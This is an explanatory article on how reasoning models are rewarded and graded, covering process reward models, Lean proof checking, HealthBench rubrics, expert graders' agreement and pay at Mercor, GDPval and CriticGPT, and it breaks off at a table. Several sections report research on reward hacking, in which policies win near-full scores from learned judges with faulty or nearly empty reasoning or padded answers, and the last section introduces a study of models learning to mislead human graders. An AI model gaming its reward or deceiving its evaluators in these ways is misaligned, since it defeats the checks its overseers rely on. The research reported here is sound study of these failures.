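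Another method derives step scores from outcomes without running continuations. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) defines a solution's reward as the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities two models assign to its text. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum over tokens that can be divided among the steps. Training needs only labels for whole solutions, and adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels brought no further improvement. But these step scores may not locate errors well. Two PRMs of this type scored about 31 on ProcessBench in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

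*ScalePRM* reports the most direct counterexample to DeepSeek's pessimism. It trained a 7-billion-parameter policy using scores from a judge that reasons about each step before scoring it. This policy outperformed the same policy trained on known correct answers, on every measure and test in the comparison, even though the judge was trained without an answer key. The result is stronger than *Math-Shepherd*'s because the competing reward was a check against the true answer rather than another learned model.

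DeepSeek later returned to learned judges too. R1's training had left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier to find faults in written proofs and uses it to reward the model that writes them. Because the verifier sometimes reported faults that did not exist, a second check, called meta-verification, tests whether the faults are real. As proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek spent more computation on verification and used the results as new training labels in place of human ones. Judging reasoning with a model is therefore no longer impractical, though the reward here is for the quality of a proof and need not be given step by step.

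### Is reward hacking inevitable?

The third reason has the most support. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems, using only the scores of open PRMs as rewards. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, while accuracy stayed below 4%. They attribute about 43% of the gain in reward to changes in style. The policy wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning for one PRM and as little as possible for Qwen's, since a nearly empty text contains few errors.

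AIME problems are probably too hard for such a small model under any reward, so the low accuracy is weak evidence of how much a PRM could improve a stronger policy. The high scores are more worrying, because they mean these PRMs gave nearly full marks to solutions that were almost all wrong.

It is less clear whether step scores are to blame, because a policy can exploit any learned judge if it trains against it for long enough. In *ScalePRM*, reward hacking was just as severe when learned judges scored only the outcome. Two judges trained on steps gave perfect rewards within 50 to 100 updates. One trained on outcomes lasted until about update 400, when training suddenly collapsed. DeepSeek's example of reward hacking also involved a model that scored whole responses for helpfulness. As the policy's helpfulness scores rose, its performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek used such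 rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage.

Simple rules removed some of the loopholes. The successful runs in *ScalePRM* required exactly one marked answer with nothing after it. Another remedy is to keep a program's check on the final answer and use step scores to add detail. *VeriGate* (2026) argues for this combination because a PRM can assess single steps, which the check cannot, but is easier to fool. The combination also did best in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, where all runs on PRM scores alone ended in hacking.

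So "inevitably" is too strong for a short training run with a good judge and strict format rules, but it fairly describes long training against a fixed PRM with no other check. The usual safeguard is a program that checks answers against the known correct ones, which is available only for the problems where step labels are least needed.

### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. Lean is a widely used proof checker and also a programming language. The user states a theorem, which becomes the first goal, and then writes a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic solves a goal or reduces it to simpler ones. Lean reports an error at any tactic that fails, and a small core program checks the finished proof.

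Checking tactics with Lean satisfies several requirements that human graders struggle to meet. A tactic is a clearly defined step, and Lean returns the same result for it every time, unaffected by polite or confident wording.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used these verdicts to train policies. If a proof passes, every tactic gets a mark of 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get one mark, and the faulty tactic and all later ones get another. DeepMind's graders followed the same rule. The method then subtracts the group's average pass rate from each mark and assigns the result to the tactic's first token, on top of GRPO's usual credit for the whole proof.

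For example, suppose one of four proofs passes. GRPO gives each token of a failed proof −0.58. Suppose one failed proof has five tactics with an error at the third, and its marks (invented here) are 0.5 before the error and 0 from there on. The first two tactics get an extra 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the last three get 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The first token of each tactic therefore ends up with −0.33 before the error and −0.83 from there on, so training discourages the sound steps less than the faulty ones.

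Kim and Yun report that this beat training on the pass-or-fail result alone in most settings, but the gains were modest. With 64 attempts per problem, the method raised one policy's score from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, but left it at about 19% on the more advanced ProofNet.

Lean reliably checks whether a tactic is valid, but a valid tactic can still be useless, so Lean's verdicts alone don't determine which steps to reward. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) compared three finer rewards with a plain reward for success or failure. A reward based on the number of tactics did slightly better than the plain reward. Rewards for reducing the number of open goals, a measure of progress, and for using more powerful tactics both did slightly worse.

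The largest demonstration of automatic checking so far involved no human grading of steps. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2). Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but reviewers found a serious gap after two months, and Wiles took a year to repair it.

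Dozens of Claude agents translated a later version of the argument into Lean in 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher. They worked on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, helped to build. The platform tracks which theorems depend on which, so that agents can work on different parts at once. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. At the 16 minutes per step that mathematicians needed for olympiad solutions, checking these theorems would take about 7,900 hours even if each were only one step long, and most are surely longer.

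The agents also proved about 800 theorems that the final proof did not use. Lean confirmed that these theorems were correct but could not determine whether they would be needed. Lean guided and verified the work in this project, but Anthropic does not describe using Lean's results as training rewards.

### Where a checker has nothing to check

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. For Fermat's theorem, a program compared Claude's statement with the one in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Most questions have no such reference version, so a person, or a model standing in for one, has to compare the formal statement with the original question. In the baker's problem, Lean would reject the claim that 60 ÷ 4 is 16. But if a policy failed to subtract the 12 rolls set aside for the staff, Lean would accept 72 ÷ 4 = 18, which is true but doesn't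 answer the question.

Even in mathematics, a checker needs formal definitions, and mathematicians have formalised only a small part of their field. Software can be checked in the same way if someone has written down exactly what it should do. In physics and chemistry, a checker can confirm a derivation but not whether its assumptions fit the experiment. In medicine, it could verify that a dose follows from a patient's weight, but not that the drug is a sensible choice for that patient. Legal interpretation, history, teaching and personal advice depend almost entirely on judgements of that kind.

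DeepSeek's simpler checks had the same limit. Guo and colleagues write that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. For such tasks, they had people create examples for the model to imitate and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred updates. Experts can also write down what a good answer must contain, as physicians did for the medical test HealthBench.

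## HealthBench: physicians write the scoring criteria

HealthBench is OpenAI's 2025 test of how well models answer health questions. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, and a model can check any number of answers against that list. Researchers call such a list a rubric, and each criterion usually has points attached. Other developers soon used rubrics as training rewards.

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the test has 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and instruction following.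 Each is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a good answer avoids. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum possible.

### Two answers and seven criteria

A medical question in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this kind of scoring works. A man weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit (40) by his weight and 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. GPT-4o wrote seven criteria from that reference answer.

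Suppose answer A repeats the patient's values, calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it within four hours. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of overcorrection, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion, shortened | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | Not met | Met |
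| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780, before noting the safer dose | 3 | Disputable | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Mentions that the deficit calls for cautious treatment | 2 | Not met | Not met |
| Fails to mention the risks of overcorrection | −1 | Applies | Does not apply |
| **Total, out of 22** | | **7 or 10** | **9** |

The fourth criterion combines two requirements, and answer A satisfies only the first. A strict grader gives A 32% and a lenient one gives it 45%, while B gets 41%. Whether the dangerous answer beats the safe one depends on this one disputable judgment. A physician could prevent this by adding a criterion that deducts 10 points for recommending the full dose at once.

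The result also depends on the weights. In one version of their training method, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the points with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With those weights, B scores 49% and wins under either reading of the fourth criterion.

### How often physicians agreed

To test the grader, OpenAI asked physicians to judge answers against 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. Exactly two physicians judged nearly every case (one answer paired with one criterion), and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

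The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. Cohen's kappa is therefore about 0.36, close to the 0.34 for DeepMind's graders on solutions with right answers. The figures also imply that when one physician judged that an answer failed a criterion, a second agreed only about half the time.

GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Its macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. The physicians' scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the seven themes, and a grader that always answered "met" would get about 0.43. *Evaluating AI Models for Healthcare with HealthBench*, a trade-press article, reports that GPT-4.1 ranked in the top half of the physicians in every theme.

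Equal agreement doesn't make a model as good a judge for training as a group of physicians, though. If different physicians make different mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel out over many answers. A single model tends to repeat its mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit them. The test also covers only 34 of the 48,562 criteria. It measures whether physicians agree that an answer meets a criterion, not whether they would have written the same criteria.

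Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians whose verdicts were unusual, but excluding them reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. In DeepMind's study, by contrast, four unreliable graders made a noticeable share of the errors.

Missing information made a larger difference. A group had separately labelled some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user had left out relevant details or phrased something ambiguously. Where the medical evidence itself was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. Doctors can agree that an answer should express doubt, but they may fill in a missing detail differently. Even so, these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even if the questions were clearer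 and more complete.

### Judging alone before discussing

Lawyers have the same difficulty. In August 2026, Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal databases and news, released Thomson, a model for work in law, tax and journalism. Kardos-Nyheim (2026) writes in *How we built Thomson* that experience can make experts less consistent, because each applies a refined intuition that the others don't share. Training a model on their judgments without reconciling them would teach it an average of incompatible standards.

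The technical report by Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), *Thomson*, sets out a procedure for raising agreement:

1. Choose experts from the right narrow specialty. A cardiologist is not automatically qualified to judge radiology.
2. Check the instructions for common faults, such as ambiguous definitions, unclear scales and missing edge cases. The report cites a survey in which 77% of published instructions had at least one such fault.
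3. Give all the experts the same trial batch, made up largely of difficult and varied cases, and have each judge it alone.
4. Let them discuss their differences, and revise the instructions.
5. Have them label the full set independently, measure agreement, and send back only the disputed items for discussion.
6. If two experts still can't agree, ask a neutral expert to decide.

Chen and colleagues attribute the procedure's effect mainly to having experts judge independently first and then discuss only the disputed items. The trial batch is meant to reveal disagreements that appear only when experts apply the instructions. If they talked first, they might settle on one person's reading and never notice that the instructions allow two. The neutral expert is there because otherwise whoever argues longer may win.

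Two physicians working alone might mark answer A differently on the criterion about 780 mEq. In discussing why, they would find that the criterion contains two requirements, and its author could split it. If they had discussed the answer before marking it, they might have agreed on a verdict and left the faulty criterion unchanged for later answers.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured how much one round of revising the criteria can improve agreement. Two annotators independently labelled 120 runs of AI agents on three questions. On one question they agreed only 65.0% of the time, so they met once to discuss the criteria, revised the guideline and independently relabelled all 120 runs. Agreement rose to 74.2%, or 11 more runs, but kappa was still only 0.31. The annotators had seen these runs before, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

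### What doctors added to model answers

OpenAI also had physicians write their own answers to HealthBench conversations. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 and o3, OpenAI's strongest models at the time, scored higher than physicians working without AI. When physicians could edit model answers, they improved the answers from September 2024 models but not those from the newer models.

This is a warning for any method that has experts write better answers for a policy to imitate, since the policy may already score as well as the experts. But the result depends on what the score measures. A doctor who gives only the one piece of advice that matters loses points for every other item on the list, while a model can easily write enough to cover most of them. The scores also still relied on physicians' expertise, because physicians had written the criteria, even though they had difficulty raising the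 scores with their own answers.

### From test scores to training rewards

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used rubrics to train a policy with 7 billion parameters. For each question, the policy wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini scored them against the question's criteria, and GRPO, the method used for DeepSeek-R1, turned the scores into training updates. They calculated the reward in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge decided on each criterion separately:

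reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Using a program to check an answer against a known one is the special case with only one criterion. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole list of criteria and rated the answer once, from 1 to 10.

Their medical dataset has about 20,000 questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each. In the explicit version, going through it once with 16 answers per question would require about 2.4 million verdicts. At one minute each, that would take a person about 40,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work. Reusing the experts' criteria at this scale is therefore practical only if a model applies them.

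In one comparison, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others. All three rubric methods in the table use the implicit version.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall rating by the judge | 23.9% |
| Overall rating by the judge, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
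| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics beat an overall rating with a reference answer by 3.1 points. Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did at least as well as the physicians'. Rubrics written without reference answers did worse, so expert knowledge still helped, but it could come from a good answer instead of a list of criteria.

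GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and the test, so some of the improvement may come from learning what this judge accepts. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that avoids this problem, another policy trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on overall ratings. The corresponding gain for policies trained on medical data and tested on HealthBench was 31%.

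Generic criteria such as "the response is concise" did worse than criteria written for each question. Kardos-Nyheim explains why with a legal example. A clause in which one party promises to cover the other's losses is important in most commercial contracts but seldom matters in a confidentiality agreement. A general criterion that rewards flagging such clauses would teach a model to waste lawyers' time. Partner-level lawyers worked full-time for months to write suitable criteria for Thomson. For some questions, a good answer needed fifteen components, but an answer with nine looked plausible.

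Models also judge answers better when the judgement is split into parts. Chen and colleagues report that, on a set of legal questions, a model's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the scores of four legal experts. The correlation rose to 0.78 with a method that first derived criteria from a reference answer and separated required content from merely helpful content. Experts who checked the derived criteria revised about 12% of them.

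In blind comparisons, 35 legal editors scored Thomson's answers to legal questions 5 to 10 points higher for completeness than those of five competing systems, but about the same for legal soundness. One would expect this pattern from a model rewarded for covering a list. But the rubrics may not be the cause, because Thomson also had several other kinds of training and, in this comparison, could search legal databases that its competitors could not.

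### How a policy can exploit criteria

A rubric gives credit for what an answer contains, so a policy can gain by writing more. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 version of the test, penalizes long answers to counter this. According to a slide deck by Onyeije (2026), an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. If the scale runs to 100, meeting an optional criterion worth 2 of 22 points adds about 9 points, which offsets the penalty for about 3,100 extra characters. The penalty discourages padding that meets no criteria, but a policy can still gain by adding long passages to meet minor ones.

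Thomson's developers also had judges check whether each claim was relevant to the question and whether removing a sentence would change the advice. Answers were penalized more for claims that contradicted the supplied documents than for claims the documents didn't mention. The reward rose with the number of supported claims, so an answer could not score well on one or two easy ones, but each additional claim added less.

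Thomson's rewards for reasoning and drafting also combine scores differently. They use the geometric mean, which for four scores is the fourth root of their product. A serious weakness lowers this more than it lowers an ordinary average. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer that gets 7, 7, 7 and 1 has a higher average than one that gets 5 on all four criteria (5.5 against 5), but a lower geometric mean (4.3 against 5). An answer that is not the requested type of document gets zero, however well written it is.

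An inconsistent judge can also make the reward unreliable. Chen and colleagues scored the same answers several times and compared the judge's variation on one answer with the differences between answers. If half of the variance in a group's scores came from the judge scoring the same answer differently, the signal was only as strong as the noise. They rejected rewards dominated by noise before training. This check can't detect a consistent bias, because a judge that always gives longer answers higher scores would pass it. They therefore also compared judges with experts.

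### Criteria for intermediate steps

Each HealthBench criterion judges one part of the model's answer, not the reasoning behind it. If answer A is marked down for recommending an unsafe dose, we can't tell from this where the model's reasoning went wrong. The model may not have learned about overcorrection, or it may have considered the risk and dismissed it.

Training combines the judge's verdicts into one number for the whole answer, which discards the division into parts. A rubric still provides more information than a right-or-wrong check, because it can distinguish between sixteen imperfect answers that would all get zero from such a check. But if answer A scores higher than the others in its group, training reinforces its unsafe recommendation along with its correct calculation.

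Criteria can also apply to the reasoning itself. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions, which checking only the final answer would miss. Such rubrics can catch the "miracle steps" found among DeepMind's trace errors.

Thomson comes closer to rewarding each step. Its research agent plans the research, searches for documents, condenses what it finds and then writes a report. Chen and colleagues recorded complete runs and stopped them at particular points. Several models then wrote the next step from the same preceding text, and the policy learned to prefer one version over another. ChatGPT's trainers had ranked alternative messages in a conversation in much the same way, but here automatic rules and models chose the better version.

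Each stage needed its own way to choose:

- **Searching:** where a search was necessary, a version that searched beat one that answered from memory. A typical answer without a search cited seven invented web addresses.
- **Condensing documents and writing the report:** a judge checked each claim against the source material. In one example, the losing summary added a court case that the source never mentioned.
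- **Planning:** Chen and colleagues had no reliable automatic measure of a good plan, so they preferred the version from the model that generally did better at research.

The later reinforcement learning also rewarded single steps, such as condensing search results, which was graded against a set of criteria. In the second stage of this training, the model carried out complete investigations and was rewarded mainly for the quality of the final report.

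These steps are easier to judge than lines of mathematical reasoning because each has a defined task and often a document to compare it with. Planning has no correct result or source text to check against, so the developers relied on the reputation of the model that wrote the plan. Legal experts wrote the research questions and the rubrics for the final reports but did not label the individual steps.

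Scoring individual steps can also fail in open-ended work when the policy stays fixed. Chen and colleagues used PRMs to guide a search for better answers and found that this made the candidates too similar. Other reward models, which chose among finished answers, recovered only about 15% of the gain available from always picking the best one. Having Thomson write a new answer based on several candidates recovered roughly 40%.

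## Mercor: what professional graders cost

Agencies supply many of the professionals who write criteria and grade answers for AI companies. Mercor, a San Francisco startup, opened in 2023 as a site that matched overseas engineers with technology companies. According to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), it moved into training data after AI developers kept asking it for experts, and now places tens of thousands of them in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 per contractor per day, or less than three hours' work at $50 an hour.

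### From an AI interview to a cancelled project

By mid-2023 Mercor's founders could no longer vet every applicant by hand, so they built an AI interviewer that held structured 20-minute video assessments, according to investment analysts at Contrary Research. The interview is much shorter for some jobs. Applicants for the job in Mercor's undated advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* submit a résumé, talk to the AI interviewer for three minutes and complete a brief paid assessment. Those who are hired write research questions, answers and evaluation materials for 10 to 20 hours a week, at $50 to $60 an hour.

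Three minutes may be enough to show whether someone can talk sensibly about their field, but not whether they can find a mistake in a proof. DeepMind and OpenAI tested that skill directly, and most of DeepMind's candidates failed. Mercor's paid assessment may test it too, though the advertisement does not describe the assessment.

The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this kind of work. One of them, whom he calls Katya, joined hundreds of others writing prompts for a chatbot, each with an ideal answer and a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. A task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. The project stopped two days after Katya started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled.

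Some contractors grade the checklists, and others use them to grade chatbots' answers. Still others write down every step they took to reach an ideal answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, so that a model can learn from those steps. The developer is then paying for examples of human reasoning, which can be a better purchase than step labels, as it was in DeepMind's experiments.

Projects end suddenly partly because of how AI companies buy data. A developer whose model is weak at chemistry might order tasks from chemists, then pause the work to see whether the first batch helps. It may then change the instructions, ask for organic chemists only, or decide it has enough data. *I Work in Hollywood*, an essay by someone from the television industry, describes a project whose chat channels and shared documents disappeared within a couple of hours. It also gives Mercor's position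 that contractors "choose when and how much to work".

Breaking up a team that labels steps is especially wasteful, because a new team has to discuss borderline cases all over again.

### Hourly rates in 2026

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on what recruiters were offering in October. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, compares each platform's median advertised rate between November 7 and December 4. The ranges in the table run from the lowest platform median to the highest.

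| Work | Advertised pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Medicine and nursing | $37–$180 | AITraining.jobs |
| Finance and accounting | $18–$180 | AITraining.jobs |
| Law | $20–$141 | AITraining.jobs |
| Software and IT | $30–$110 | AITraining.jobs |
| Mathematics and science, jobs open to US residents | $90 (median) | AITraining.jobs |
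| Generalists at Mercor | $50–$60 | Mercor |

The $400 for attorneys is the maximum for particular openings, and no platform's median for law comes near it. The ranges are so wide partly because platforms recruit in different countries and partly because "medicine and nursing" covers very different jobs. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* puts the median for all kinds of work at $50, based on 3,262 advertised rates.

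### What 800,000 step labels would cost

Labeling 800,000 steps would take 215,000 hours at the pace of the mathematicians who graded olympiad proofs. The table shows the cost of that work at $50 an hour, the median rate for all AI training jobs, and at $90 an hour, the median for mathematics and science.

| | At $50 an hour | At $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One step (16 minutes) | $13 | $24 |
| One solution (2.5 hours) | $125 | $225 |
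| 8,000 steps | $108,000 | $194,000 |
| 800,000 steps | $10.8 million | $19.4 million |

The higher rate is more realistic because a typical job paying $50 an hour does not require a graduate degree in mathematics. Both columns assume that contractors receive the advertised rate for every hour, that later proofs take as long as the first 200, and that the developer keeps every label. Having a second person grade everything independently, to measure agreement, would add about 129,000 hours, even without further reviews. At $90 an hour, the total would then be $31 million.

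The table also leaves out the agency's share. If an agency kept 30% (an invented figure) of what its client paid, the client would pay $27.6 million for the graders to receive $19.4 million.

A large AI company could afford the $19.4 million. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a Time magazine estimate that each leading laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on human data. Lu writes for a recruitment software company with an interest in a growing market, but even if the true figure were half as large, $19.4 million would be less than 4% of it. That is also less than Mercor pays its contractors in five days. A university group could hardly raise that much, though it might manage the $194,000 for 8,000 labels.

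Recruiting the graders would be harder. If each worked 15 hours a week for 50 weeks, the job would take nearly 290 mathematicians, more than five times as many as graded Hard2Verify. Hiring that many at once might also push the rate above $90.

The price of each useful task can also rise while hourly pay stays the same. Developers often want only tasks that their model still gets wrong. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes an expert who could find three or four such tasks a week in linguistics while helping to train OpenAI's o3. With GPT-5, he found one or two. If he worked 40 hours a week at $50 an hour, the average price of a task would have risen from about $570 to $1,330. The same could happen with step labels, since graders would have to read more correct steps to find each mistake as the policy improved.

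### Which prices are public

Pay rates for graders are advertised publicly, and a few research projects, such as LSR-Ben and DeltaBench, have published what they paid per item. The PRM800K paper gives no price. Its one timed record gives an estimate of 7,800 hours of grading, which would cost about $700,000 at today's rate of $90 an hour. The actual wage bill was probably lower, because its graders earned little more than teaching assistants.

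Much less is known about what AI companies pay agencies like Mercor, how much of the work they reject, and how they divide the money between step labels, rubrics and finished examples. Contractors usually can't fill these gaps, because their agreements forbid them to describe the work in any detail and managers refer to the customer only as "the client".

### Specialists and skilled outsiders

Developers pay more for specialists, hoping they will notice what other intelligent people miss. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) measured this advantage with *GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in a question's field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

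Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the outsiders scored only 9 points above chance after half an hour. A physicist who grades chemistry may therefore do little better than guessing on the hardest steps, and a general qualification such as "PhD in science" does not guarantee a useful label. The specialists did far better but still missed about a third of the questions. Their score rose to 74% when clear mistakes they later recognised were left out. Models have since outscored both groups on this test, but it is still a good measure of how narrow human expertise is.

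Specialists also write wrong answers into tests. Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, collects about 2,500 very difficult questions from academics around the world. The research organisation FutureHouse audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions and reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers. The exam's makers had experts recheck some of these questions and estimated that about 18% were faulty. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

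The original reviewers did not have to verify an author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. This saved a lot of money, but five minutes is often too short to check a question that took a specialist days to write. A test with an error rate of 18% can still be useful for comparing models, since they all face the same faulty questions. But if a developer used the same answers as training rewards, the policy would be rewarded for reproducing the error instead of for being right on nearly one question in five.

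### GDPval: professionals judge professional work

Unlike exam questions, the work professionals do in their jobs often has no single right answer. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals judge this kind of work. The test, built at OpenAI, covers 44 occupations, from nursing to real estate. Each of its 1,320 tasks requires a finished product, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a legal document, and takes a professional seven hours on average.

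OpenAI's requirements for task writers were much stricter than those in Mercor's advertisement for generalists. The writers needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten applicants got to contribute. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average.

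For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. OpenAI collected three responses to each task from every model and had three people grade each response, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At one hour and $90 per comparison, grading a single model would cost about $180,000, unless graders saved time by ranking several responses together. Patwardhan and colleagues write that the experts who created the tasks were well paid, but give no rates.

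The professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. To calculate this, the researchers scored each verdict H as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

If one accountant prefers the model's spreadsheet and another calls it a tie, their agreement is 1 − |1 − 0.5| = 0.5. Someone who always answered "tie" would therefore score at least 50% agreement with any colleague, so the 70.8% is closer to the bottom of the scale than it looks. It is slightly lower than the 72.6% among InstructGPT's contractors, who judged short answers and mostly had no special expertise. That comparison is rough because the two studies may have treated ties differently. Experience evidently does not make people agree about which of two good products is better, and physicians had similar trouble with HealthBench's criteria.

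Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work graders could easily tell from a professional's. This makes such comparisons less useful for training strong models, because the same hour of expert time produces a less certain judgment as the model gets better.

An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, 5 points less than they agreed with each other. It is much cheaper than the professionals, but it agreed with them less about work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models often favour their own answers. A model trained with a closely related grader could learn to exploit that preference. The automatic grader also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, and the researchers do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

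The professionals' written reasons may have been more useful than their verdicts. A verdict gives a single mark to seven hours of work, which makes it very hard to tell which steps helped or hurt. The reasons showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed instructions. OpenAI then wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its layouts and calculations. Serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and the share of comparisons that GPT-5 won rose by 5 percentage points. This required no training and no labels for the steps GPT-5 had taken to produce the files.

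### Deadlines, chatbots and pay cuts

Even a qualified grader needs time to read. Dzieza describes a retail specialist whose job was to invent requests for inventory dashboards that a model could not fulfil. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request they would fail. Then she had another chatbot make the text sound more human.

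Data companies sell verified human expertise, so they forbid graders to use AI. They say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and catch people who use AI, and their employees describe a constant struggle to keep AI-written work out. If some of it gets through, the developer pays professional rates for a chatbot's judgement. Errors in these step labels would be hard to detect, because a chatbot's labels can be consistent and well written, and two graders who secretly consult the same chatbot will agree even when both are wrong.

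Time pressure can also lead contractors to underreport their hours. One told Dzieza that he stopped the clock while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid when a task ran over. Others who admitted to exceeding the target were gone the next day. The recorded hours then understate the time and cost of the work, and managers who use them to set the next target will set it too low. A grader checking a proof can meet such a target most easily by accepting steps without checking them.

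Rates can also fall for the same work. About 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor at $21 an hour when Mercor ended the project and invited them to a new one, which paid $16 an hour for the same work. Mercor faces at least three class-action lawsuits, in which the plaintiffs argue that it controls its workers so closely that it should treat them as employees rather than independent contractors. Heidi Hagberg, a spokesperson for Mercor, replied that this is project-based contract work, which can be extended, paused or ended at any time as clients' needs change. In Hagberg's view, many complaints come from people who expected something more like a full-time job.

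## CriticGPT: a model helps the graders

Data companies forbid graders to consult chatbots, but in 2024 OpenAI tested giving its graders an AI assistant. CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, wrote comments on mistakes in ChatGPT's answers. It caught more bugs than the graders did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Later studies found that an assistant can help people judge difficult work, but people often follow it when it is wrong.

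### When a policy learns to convince graders

If a wrong answer looks right, graders approve it, and training makes such answers more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs.

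Thirty-five graders hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

The rewards in training imitated human judgement. For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbots' answers. Programs earned a reward if they passed the two easiest tests, because graders in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how the graders' verdicts changed after training. The last column covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

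| Task and reward | Approval of outputs | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
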